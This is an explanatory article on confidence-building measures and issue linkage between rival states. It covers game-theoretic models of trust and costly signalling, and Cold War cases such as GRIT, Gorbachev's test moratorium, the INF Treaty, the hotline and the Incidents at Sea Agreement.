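# Confidence-building measures and issue linkage in international cooperation

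## What are confidence-building measures and issue linkage?

Confidence-building measures and issue linkage are diplomatic tools for governments that want to cooperate but cannot rely on each other's word. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a limited step that makes rivals' military or technical conduct more open or predictable without reducing their capabilities. Issue linkage means settling several issues together, or making conduct on one issue depend on conduct on another.

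The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a familiar CBM. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and neither gave up any weapons in exchange. In *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, Krepon treats the hotline as the first in a set of CBMs that later included rules for warships operating close together.

The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization, is an example of issue linkage. Governments decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the resulting agreements as a package. *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) describes how this required countries that wanted lower tariffs abroad to also accept rules on intellectual property and foreign investment.

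### Why governments that would gain from cooperating fail to

Two governments that both prefer restraint to an arms race may still end up in one. They may not know each other's intentions, there may be no available bargain that leaves both better off, and no court can force either to keep any bargain they make.

States can distrust each other's intentions even when none of them is an aggressor. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how steps one state takes for its own safety can make another feel less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states may not have such an option. Britain before the First World War needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British saw it as an offensive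 weapon aimed at them. Jervis judges this view partly right, but the British overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not see it. A government that is sure its arms are defensive, and assumes everyone else knows this, will take any objection as evidence of bad intent. Jervis cites the American Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told the Senate in 1949 that a nation complaining about the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. The opposite mistake can do more harm. British leaders in the 1930s wrongly treated Hitler as an insecure neighbour with limited grievances who could be reassured.

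### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory models these problems as a simple game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player's payoff is T for exploiting the other (defecting while the other cooperates), R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for being exploited.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects and have enough evidence to convict them only on a minor charge. If both keep silent, both get light sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both stay silent than if both talk. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, writes this order of preference in a form equivalent to T > R > P > S.

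The assurance game, or stag hunt, comes from a story of Rousseau's. If all the hunters hold their positions, they catch a stag and eat well. If one of them chases a rabbit, he eats lightly and the others go hungry. The payoffs rank R > T > P > S, which differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that mutual cooperation (R) is worth more than exploiting a cooperative partner (T).

| Outcome for a player | Letter | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
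|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the other | T | 4 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | R | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | P | 2 | 2 |
| Is exploited | S | 1 | 1 |

With these illustrative numbers, let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. In the assurance game, cooperating is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and defecting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so cooperating is better whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) and defecting is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so defecting is better by exactly 1 at every value of p. The swap matters because good news about the other player can change a decision in the assurance game but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

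W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* defines an equilibrium as an outcome where each side is already making its best response to the other. The prisoner's dilemma, played once, has one equilibrium, mutual defection. The assurance game has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the players can get stuck in mutual defection even though they would all prefer mutual cooperation.

The amount of trust needed for cooperation in the assurance game depends heavily on S, the payoff from being exploited. If being exploited means conquest, and S is therefore −7 instead of 1, cooperation is the better choice only when p, the probability that the other side cooperates, is above nine tenths. Jervis makes the same argument without numbers. He says that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states that could survive being cheated can wait and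 see.

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier when the game is repeated. If the players expect to meet again and do not know which round will be the last, each has to weigh the gain from cheating now against the loss of later cooperation. Agreements can therefore hold without a court to enforce them. But as Oye points out, the threat of future reprisals weakens when players cannot reliably detect cheating, and governments may be unable to spot each other's arms control violations or disguised export subsidies.

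Trust and enforcement cannot help when at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation (P > R), because no deal is then possible on that issue. Oye calls this situation Deadlock and advises analysts who see a conflict to suspect it before asking why the parties missed a common interest.

### Confidence-building measures

CBMs are usually sorted by what the parties agree to do. Communication measures, such as hotlines and joint crisis centres, let the parties talk when something goes wrong. Notification measures commit a state to announcing exercises or troop movements in advance. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for instance, called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Observation and inspection measures let a state see for itself what the other side's forces are doing. Krepon reports that under a 1974 agreement, Egypt and Israel accepted reconnaissance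 flights, on six hours' notice, along the middle of the buffer zone between their armies. Constraint measures restrict what forces may do or where they may go, for example by capping the size of exercises or by keeping attack aircraft and bridging equipment, which an invading army would need, out of a border area.

Ordinary arms control caps or cuts weapons and troops, while a confidence-building measure (CBM) leaves their numbers unchanged and changes what a rival can see or predict about them. Constraint measures are the CBMs most like arms control, because an army that must keep its bridging equipment in the rear is less able to attack by surprise, even though it owns as much equipment as before.

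Specialists have never quite agreed on what counts as a CBM. James Macintosh, in a paper included in Dewitt, Huldt and colleagues (1984), *Confidence-Building Measures in the 1980s*, classed CBMs as a type of arms control. Most writers he surveyed disagreed, though he suspected they meant only that CBMs do not reduce forces. He found that a deliberately general definition also covered the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet writers applied the term even more broadly, to trade, scientific exchange and nearly any treaty. A narrow definition is useful in practice because it is very hard to find out whether openness does any good by itself if treaties that limit weapons also count as CBMs.

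Verification differs from confidence-building in its purpose, which is to establish whether a state is keeping a particular promise, such as a ceiling on missiles. An inspector therefore needs a rule to check against. An observer at a military exercise may have no such rule, and attends so that the observer's government can satisfy itself that the exercise is only an exercise. The methods still overlap a good deal. Krepon notes that the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to mandatory on-site inspections in a CBM accord, the 1986 Stockholm agreement, which was meant to ease worries about large exercises.

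The aim of CBMs is clearest in a definition by Johan Holst and Karen Melander, quoted by Macintosh: "the communication of credible evidence of the absence of feared threats". The main difficulty is making the evidence credible, since a state planning an attack would also be glad to offer reassurance. Later theorists therefore look for costly signals, acts that a state with hostile intentions would be unwilling to take. Macintosh complained in 1984 that scholars had no plausible account of how CBMs overcome mistrust and simply assumed that more accurate information would calm people down.

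Still, CBMs are fairly clearly aimed at uncertainty about intentions. In the assurance game, they are meant to raise p. Jervis thinks that when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to, inspection can ease the security dilemma by relieving immediate worries and giving warning of later dangers. He adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive in future.

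Confidence-building measures (CBMs) do not create a bargain where none exists. A hotline does not increase what either party would gain from a settlement, and it will not dissuade a government that has decided war is worthwhile. David Dewitt, writing on the Arab-Israeli conflict in the same 1984 collection, cites Egypt's limited war of 1973 and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982 as deliberate wars of this kind. He expected CBMs to be of marginal use against such wars, except that a breach of the measures would give early warning. CBMs can make a violation easier to notice, but they do not enforce anything, so someone must still be willing to respond.

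CBMs are also easier to agree on because they are modest. Krepon argues that the parties do not need equal forces or the same motives, as long as each sees some value in the step and it does not make matters worse. He says CBMs can accompany peacemaking but cannot replace it.

Governments proposed and adopted confidence-building measures before the Helsinki Final Act established the term in diplomacy. President Eisenhower proposed mutual aerial inspection, "Open Skies", in 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in the 1960s and signed an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea in 1972.

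### Issue linkage

Economists usually follow Giovanni Maggi in distinguishing three kinds of linkage, which Conconi describes in her survey. Negotiation linkage means bargaining over several issues as one package, as in the Uruguay Round, so that a loss on one can be offset by a gain on another. Enforcement linkage means responding to a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on others, such as by imposing tariffs after a country breaks an environmental promise. Participation linkage means penalising or excluding those who stay outside an agreement, usually through trade. An example is William Nordhaus's proposed "climate club", whose members would charge import duties on goods from countries that had not joined.

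Any of these linkages can be an exchange or a threat. A government that turns down an exchange keeps what it already had, while one that defies a threat ends up worse off than before. The European Union uses both in the tariff preferences it grants to developing countries. It offers extra preferences to vulnerable countries that ratify conventions on human rights, labour and the environment, and it can withdraw existing preferences from a country that violates the conventions on forced labour.

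In negotiation linkage, parties normally trade concessions across issues, although one party can also block a whole package to extract concessions. Enforcement linkage relies on threats, but governments may accept those threats in advance as part of a deal they want. Participation linkage usually involves threatening governments that have signed nothing. A more valuable relationship gives each side more to lose, and so makes threats to end it more powerful. Jervis recalls that de Gaulle extracted concessions from his partners by threatening to break up the Common Market. Leaders who foresee such pressure may avoid close ties.

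Issue linkage has its sources in the diplomacy of the Nixon administration, in which Henry Kissinger tied matters that Moscow cared about to Soviet restraint elsewhere, and in the economic theory of exchange. Conconi starts from an idea associated with Ronald Coase, that parties who can trade concessions freely will reach an efficient bargain whatever rights each began with. In principle they could do this with side payments, meaning money or another benefit given to a party that would otherwise lose. Governments rarely pay each other in cash for policy concessions, so they have to offer a concession on a second issue instead. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022) traces the economic argument to Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett, who showed in 1979 how linkage could overcome disputes over the division of gains where side payments were absent. They also warned that linkage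 becomes harder as the number of parties and interests grows.

Negotiation linkage addresses the lack of a bargain by combining two issues that each offer one side nothing but may together benefit both. Oye describes this as combining dissimilar games. Enforcement linkage addresses the lack of a court by giving countries that cheat more to lose. Participation linkage also addresses the lack of a court, but it targets countries outside the agreement, putting them at a disadvantage if they benefit from other countries' efforts without joining.

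The two tools can appear in one negotiation. The CBMs at Helsinki were part of a wider bargain. The participants grouped the issues into "baskets", and by Krepon's account the East hoped for economic gains while the West wanted better human rights records.

Issue linkage does little to reduce uncertainty about intentions. Adding trade to arms negotiations does not show a government whether its rival is preparing to cheat, and a threat to withdraw trade does little to deter a breach that nobody can detect. For this reason, the EU requires countries that want its extra trade preferences to accept monitoring of how they carry out the conventions they have ratified.

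## How can small steps build trust between rivals?

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood described the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoke equally threatening replies. To reverse it, he proposed that one side start making small concessions without waiting for negotiations and invite the other to respond in kind. He called the plan GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

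An article in the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) gives six of Osgood's rules for the side that goes first:

1. It adjusts the risk it takes to how much the opponent has given in return.
2. It varies its initiatives by place and by subject, including science, economics, culture and law as well as weapons.
3. It keeps the subject, place and timing of each initiative unpredictable until the announcement.
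4. It must sincerely want to reduce tension, because insincerity soon shows.
5. It announces each initiative publicly before carrying it out, presents it as part of a deliberate policy, and explicitly invites a response.
6. It continues for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

The initiator has to apply the first and sixth rules together. A government that gave up after one unanswered gesture would leave a suspicious rival little time to reconsider, while one that kept improving its offer without a response would make concessions and get nothing in return. Osgood's initiator therefore keeps making low-risk moves and takes larger risks only when the opponent responds. He called the process "more like courtship than marriage" because each side makes its own moves while watching the other.

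According to Harvard's Belfer Center, Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. That makes GRIT fairly safe to try, but a government that plans to cheat may lose as little by taking such a step as a well-meaning government would.

### When a signal shows good intentions

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd presents a formal theory of how players can build trust. He distinguishes trustworthy players, who would return cooperation, from untrustworthy players, who would exploit it. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks for mutual cooperation. They do this by sending costly signals that untrustworthy players would be unwilling to send.

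The logic is easiest to follow when only one side's intentions are in doubt. Suppose a trustworthy receiver must decide whether to cooperate with a sender who may not be trustworthy. The receiver has the same payoffs as in the earlier assurance game (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2), except that being exploited is worth 0 instead of 1. A trustworthy sender will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will defect. If q is the probability that the sender is trustworthy, cooperating is worth 4q to the receiver on average, and defecting is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting only if q is at least two thirds.

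Suppose q starts at one half, so the receiver would defect. The sender then takes a step that every trustworthy sender would take. The receiver can be certain that this sender is trustworthy if no untrustworthy sender would copy the step, but learns nothing if they all would. When a fraction m of untrustworthy senders would copy it, the receiver's new estimate of q is 1/(1 + m). This reaches the two thirds needed to persuade the receiver only if m is at most one half.

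Whether they copy it depends on how much they gain by being believed. A trustworthy sender gains 2, because it gets 4 from mutual cooperation instead of 2 from mutual defection. An untrustworthy sender gains 3, because it gets 5 from exploiting a receiver who believes it instead of 2 from mutual defection.

| Sender | Gain if believed | Net gain if the step costs everyone 1 | Net gain if the step costs a trustworthy sender 1 and an untrustworthy sender 4 |
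|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Untrustworthy | 3 | 2 | −1 |

A bigger sacrifice does not help a government show that it is trustworthy if an untrustworthy government would lose just as much by making it. If being trusted is worth 2 to a trustworthy government and 3 to an untrustworthy one, both gain from a step that makes them lose less than 2, but only the untrustworthy one gains if the loss is between 2 and 3. A step that makes a trustworthy government lose 1 and an untrustworthy one lose 4 does distinguish them, because only the trustworthy one gains overall. Giving up weapons that are mainly useful for attack might work this way, since a government with no plans to attack loses less by it.

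Many confidence-building measures (CBMs) cannot prove good intent, because an aggressor can agree to them about as easily as any other government. A hotline is one example. It can still help two trustworthy governments coordinate, since they may only need a way to tell each other that they are ready to cooperate. CBMs can also reveal particular facts. An observer who counts the tanks at a military exercise learns how many are there, whatever the host intends to do with them later.

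Diplomats use the term "costly signal" more loosely. Kemp's *Costly Signals*, which discusses possible steps to calm the war between Russia and Ukraine, says that people sometimes apply the term to CBMs in general. He means that the government that moves first may face accusations of appeasement at home, and that a government that fails to respond may damage its reputation. But a government's willingness to risk accusations of appeasement is evidence of good intent only if they would be harder to bear for a government that planned to cheat than for an honest one. A government that planned to cheat might put up with much criticism if it expected to gain from the deception.

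### Starting small

A step can require a greater sacrifice from an untrustworthy player if it offers a real chance to cheat, and the other player can then see whether it does. In Kydd's model, the players make the same choice twice, and the stakes in the first round can be larger or smaller than in the second. A small first round limits how much a trustworthy player can lose to betrayal, but it also lets an untrustworthy player give up little by behaving well while it waits for the larger prize.

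The payoffs in an experiment from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) illustrate the trade-off. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 for mutual cooperation, 67 cents for exploiting the other player, 33 cents for mutual defection and nothing for being exploited. An untrustworthy player earned $1 for exploiting the other player and 67 cents for mutual cooperation, with the other amounts unchanged.

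Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, and the first round is worth a fifth as much as the second. An untrustworthy player who cooperates in the first round gives up about 7 cents, whatever the other player does. If the other player is trustworthy and believes the signal, the untrustworthy player gains an extra 67 cents in the second round. Since this has a one-in-three chance of happening, the average gain is 22 cents, so it pays to pretend. If the first round is worth four fifths as much as the second, pretending costs 27 cents and no longer pays.

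The first round can also be too large. At the same level of trust, cooperating in a first round worth twice as much as the second costs a trustworthy player 22 cents on average, which is as much as the player can expect to gain from being believed. Cooperating in the first round is therefore a clear signal when that round is worth between two thirds and twice as much as the second.

More generally, if each player has a probability t of being trustworthy, then with these payoffs the first round must be worth at least 2t times as much as the second. If t is below one half, the first round must also be worth no more than 2t/(1 − 2t) times as much. When t is one tenth, for example, the first round must be worth between 20% and 25% as much as the second. A suitable first step always exists, but the range of suitable sizes becomes very narrow when trust is low.

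In his 2005 book on trust, Kydd concluded that states which only want security can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. Offensive realism, the opposing school, holds that states have to assume the worst about each other. According to Yoder and Haynes, offensive realists see a "Goldilocks problem", in which signals are either too risky for trustworthy states to send or too safe to be believed. The arithmetic supports Kydd in principle, but no government can measure the value of a concession precisely enough to be sure it falls between 0.20 and 0.25.

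Dividing the process into many small steps does not necessarily help either. An untrustworthy player can go along with all of them if the prize at the end is large enough. The earlier steps are a strong signal of trustworthiness only if such a player would lose more by taking them all together than it expects to gain by cheating later.

### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the two-round model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in 18 sessions at Purdue University. For each game, a computer paired the players at random and told each player their own type and the probability that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. Before the second round, the players saw what their partner had done in the first, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and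 said how confident they were.

Larger first steps were better evidence of good intent. When the first round was worth one-fifth as much as the second, trustworthy players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated in it. When it was worth twice as much, they made up nearly 85 per cent. Players also became more confident in a partner who had cooperated at higher stakes. But trustworthy players were less willing to take the risk when the stakes were high, so pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Kydd's model predicts this pattern.

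Players cooperated much less than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that every pair of trustworthy players will cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest cooperation rate for any level of first-round stakes was just over 40 per cent. Even when the chance that a partner was trustworthy was two thirds, the rate never rose above 54 per cent. When the chance was one third, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes.

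Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. Trustworthy players defected in the first round 43.4 per cent of the time in conditions where cooperating had the higher expected payoff. In one of these conditions, cooperating earned 91 cents on average and defecting earned 65. In conditions of this kind, players who defected also learned less from a partner's cooperation. They guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Practice made no meaningful difference to how people played.

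The players were Purdue undergraduates, and Yoder and Haynes accept that officials might play more rationally. But they deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and governments rarely know the odds that a rival is trustworthy. The experiment also leaves out much of GRIT. The players could not announce their moves or invite a response, and they had two rounds with each partner instead of a long campaign. The experiment therefore gives reasonable support to the idea that the size of the first step matters, but little evidence on whether Osgood's full programme would work.

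### Kennedy's initiatives of 1963

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. Clinton St. Quarterly reports that the Soviets also agreed not to test in the atmosphere during negotiations on a test ban treaty, and that the two sides agreed on the hotline within ten days of the speech.

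This looks a lot like GRIT, but Kennedy may not have been following Osgood. The Belfer Center says Kennedy knew Osgood's book, which had come out the year before. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Kennedy may have known the book without discussing it with Bundy. Still, if Bundy was right about the plans, the Soviets had no graduated programme to respond to.

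The exchange had slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, attributes the slowdown to the exchange's success. The Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, and Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood. Officials worried that hopes for further agreements were running too high. West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was approaching. Kennedy's difficulties came largely from his allies and voters, while Osgood's rules cover how an initiator should treat its opponent.

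The events of 1963 are ambiguous evidence for the theory. The two governments responded to each other quickly, as Osgood hoped, but neither made a concession that closed off its future options. The test ban they signed that summer still allowed underground testing. An untrustworthy government could have made the same gestures, so by Kydd's reasoning they should have been weak evidence of trustworthiness. The missile crisis of the previous autumn had given both leaders strong reasons to want calmer relations, and the speech may simply have helped them coordinate. They might have reached the test ban without the speech.

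### Gorbachev's test moratorium

The United States did not match Mikhail Gorbachev's first major unilateral step. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) describes how he renewed the moratorium several times and kept to it for about 19 months, during which the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

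American officials had several reasons to think that Moscow gave up very little by observing the moratorium. Some believed the Soviets had carried out unusually many tests just before it began. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had finished their tests and wanted to stop the United States from catching up. The United States was also still modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Officials remembered that Khrushchev had started a moratorium in 1958 and abruptly resumed testing three years later, and many did not want another one without verification.

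Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev was trying to hold back Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative. They may have been partly right. Bidgood and Revill cite a Soviet paper, prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit, that describes how limits on testing could restrict American work on directed-energy weapons. A step that benefits the government taking it can still be a sincere attempt to reduce tension, but the benefit makes it weaker evidence of good intent.

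The way Gorbachev announced the moratorium also worked against him. He told Reagan in a private letter and went public the next day. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, said this was how the Soviets typically acted when no agreement was expected. Washington replied in much the same way. Just before the Soviet announcement, it rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, and the Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

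In effect, Gorbachev had followed Osgood's rules about public announcements and persistence, but officials took the publicity as a sign of propaganda. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss an initiative privately with the other side before announcing it. To improve the chances of a response, they recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, taken when both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation. Such steps conflict with Osgood's preference for small, reversible ones but fit Kydd's theory better. Bidgood and Revill base their advice on only three cases, all American or Soviet.

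Although the moratorium went unanswered, Bidgood and Revill think it helped revive discussion of test limits, which led to a joint verification experiment in 1988 and the ratification of two older testing treaties in 1990. An unanswered initiative may also slow an arms race for a while. In a contribution to their study, Dmitry Stefanovich argues that Russia's 2019 moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles did this to some extent in Europe before it ended.

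### The concessions of 1987 and 1988

Gorbachev later made larger concessions. In 1987 he dropped his demand that any agreement on intermediate-range missiles also restrict American missile defences. That December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. A year later, he told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, along with units equipped for assault river crossings.

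Kydd treats the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal from Moscow in this period. According to his theory, the concessions were persuasive because a state that planned to intimidate or invade western Europe would have found them much harder to make. Intermediate-range missiles could threaten western European cities, and tanks and river-crossing units are particularly useful to an attacking army. The test moratorium had taken nothing comparable away from Soviet forces in Europe.

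American attitudes changed over these years. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, but in Moscow in May 1988 he said the phrase belonged to another era. The troop cuts came later, so they cannot explain his change of mind, although they may have persuaded others.

The sequence fits Kydd's theory better than it fits GRIT, since the INF Treaty was a negotiated agreement that bound both sides. But economic pressure may also explain it, because the Soviet economy was in trouble and Gorbachev badly wanted to spend less on defence. An untrustworthy leader under the same pressure might have made some of the same cuts, so they may be a weaker signal of trustworthiness than their size suggests.

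### Other explanations for why governments believe signals

Some scholars think officials pay more attention to what a foreign leader risks than to what the state gives up. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) argues that American policymakers believed Soviet signals when Soviet leaders risked their own political position. A leader can do this by acting against the interests of powerful groups at home, such as the military. A leader who takes no such risk may be able to shift the harm from a failed signal onto the population.

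Bowen examines nine cases of Soviet reassurance, mostly through archival research, and finds support for this theory. By his assessment, American officials judged the Soviet signal correctly in five cases and misjudged it in four. They got the troop cuts of 1956 wrong and those of 1988 right, so the rule that troop cuts are credible because they are costly does not explain the difference. His explanation still has to meet Kydd's condition that angering the generals shows good intent only if a leader who secretly planned to cheat would be less willing to do it.

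Domestic policy can also reveal a government's international intentions, according to research by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors. Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises their argument that such policies give a rival little opportunity to exploit them. Gorbachev released the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile in 1986, and over the next two years he allowed more open debate and some private business. The benefits he expected from these reforms depended little on what Washington did.

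In terms of the earlier example, such a domestic reform largely removes the danger of receiving S, the payoff for being exploited. A trustworthy government can therefore take a large step even when it has very little trust in its rival. The reforms also came before the INF Treaty, which Kydd's account does not explain so well. But they are evidence about foreign policy only if governments that reform at home also tend to be trustworthy abroad, and a government could free its dissidents and still want to dominate its neighbours.

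Historians often give more weight to the leaders' personal relationship. Greiner argues in *The INF Treaty in Perspective* that the two sides would never have withdrawn the missiles if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* focuses more on how Gorbachev's view of the United States changed, partly because of his inner circle's influence and partly because he understood the security dilemma. It also treats accepting verification as an act of trust, because inspections make a state vulnerable. On this view, some trust has to exist before a state sends the costly signal, whereas in Kydd's model the signal can create it.

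It is hard to choose between these accounts by looking only at the end of the Cold War. Within about three years Gorbachev reformed his own country, met Reagan repeatedly, gave up missiles and confronted his generals, so each theory can explain the same success. Bowen's study is more useful because it includes signals that American officials misjudged, and he compares his theory with an explanation based on face-to-face meetings.

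### Does distrust prevent signals from working?

Small steps may fail to build trust because officials interpret signals through what they already believe. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that distrust can lead policymakers to dismiss a rival's cooperative signals, so states with compatible aims may fail to cooperate.

Part of this is rational, because a suspicious government should demand stronger evidence. In the worked example, the receiver initially saw a one-half chance that the sender was trustworthy, and a signal could persuade it even if half of untrustworthy senders copied it. If the receiver had initially seen only a one-fifth chance, the signal would persuade it only if no more than one in eight untrustworthy senders would copy it.

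The harder problem is that distrust also affects how much the receiver thinks a sender would lose by taking a step. The example assumes both sides know that an untrustworthy sender would lose 4. If the receiver thinks the loss is only 1, it will conclude that anyone would take the step, and it will learn nothing even from a sincere sender. Reagan saw the test moratorium this way. He believed the Soviets had no more tests to do, so he learned very little from their restraint.

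*Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* recommends either unilateral concessions or a series of limited agreements that let each side test the other's good faith while risking little. Either may fail with a sufficiently suspicious observer, who can always find a hidden motive. But distrust is not usually that complete. In the experiment by Yoder and Haynes, even the trustworthy players who wrongly defected in the first round became more trusting after seeing a partner cooperate. Their average estimate of the chance that the partner was trustworthy rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for those who had cooperated.

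## What did confidence-building measures achieve in the Cold War and after?

Few of the CBMs that Washington and Moscow adopted during the Cold War required the kind of sacrifice that proves good intentions. They dealt with specific dangers, such as slow communication in a crisis, a collision at sea or a military exercise that looked like the start of an invasion. The evidence that they helped is strongest for the rules at sea, where encounters were frequent enough to count, and weakest for the measures against surprise attack in Europe, because neither alliance ever attempted one.

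### The hotline

Formal messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline set up in 1963 was a direct teletype link. It carried text because speech would have made mistranslation and hasty replies more likely.

The two governments first made serious use of the Washington-Moscow hotline in June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, contacted President Johnson on the opening day of the Arab-Israeli war. They exchanged about 20 messages over the six days of fighting. The hotline was probably most useful on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline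 to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved American warships closer to the coast.

In October 1973 Moscow used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire with Egypt. But the most alarming messages of that crisis went through the Soviet embassy in Washington. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops to the area on his own, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide before replying through the embassy. Neither leader used the hotline to calm the other, although it was fast and had been available all evening.

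Both governments still thought the hotline worth improving. Darilek notes in *East–West Confidence-Building* that they agreed in 1984 to add facsimile transmission. He sees the hotline as part of a wider change in which adversaries gained a recognised right to ask each other questions and expect answers.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s. Crews bumped ships on purpose, staged mock attacks and flew low over decks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of the USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone on the plane.

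The U.S. and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, sets out its main rules. Ships had to keep well clear of each other, and a ship watching a foreign vessel could not endanger or obstruct it. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots had to take particular care near ships that were launching or recovering aircraft. A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff settled the text in only two nine-day sessions and left out encounters between submarines at the United States' insistence.

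Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. This is the best-known figure for the agreement, but he takes it from a 2009 article by a retired American admiral and does not explain how the incidents were counted. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial fall over the first decade. Détente, the general easing of tension in the early 1970s, may have contributed to the improvement. The two navies signed the agreement during a summit between Nixon and Brezhnev.

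The agreement's record when relations were bad is therefore more informative. During the 1973 war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean, and Pedrozo says no serious incident occurred between them. In spring 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of repeated violations against the USS Harlan County, which was observing a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, says American officials considered postponing that year's review meeting in protest, but a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow in May, discussed the violations and declined the usual entertainment outside the capital.

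These annual meetings gave naval officers a routine way to correct each other's behaviour. In 1983 the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, his officers raised it at the next review and it stopped. The Americans in turn changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Later that year the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, and Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for wreckage. The American Pacific commander, Admiral Sylvester Foley, recalled that the United States protested under the agreement and the interference ended.

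The rules did not end dangerous behaviour. Winkler's *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's review of the book. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement covered conduct on the high seas but could not settle where they began. In April 2016 a Russian jet passed an estimated 30 feet from an American destroyer in the Baltic (Stars and Stripes, 2016). Two months later the two countries reaffirmed the agreement at a meeting in Naples, and the U.S. Navy recorded another annual consultation in Moscow in May 2021.

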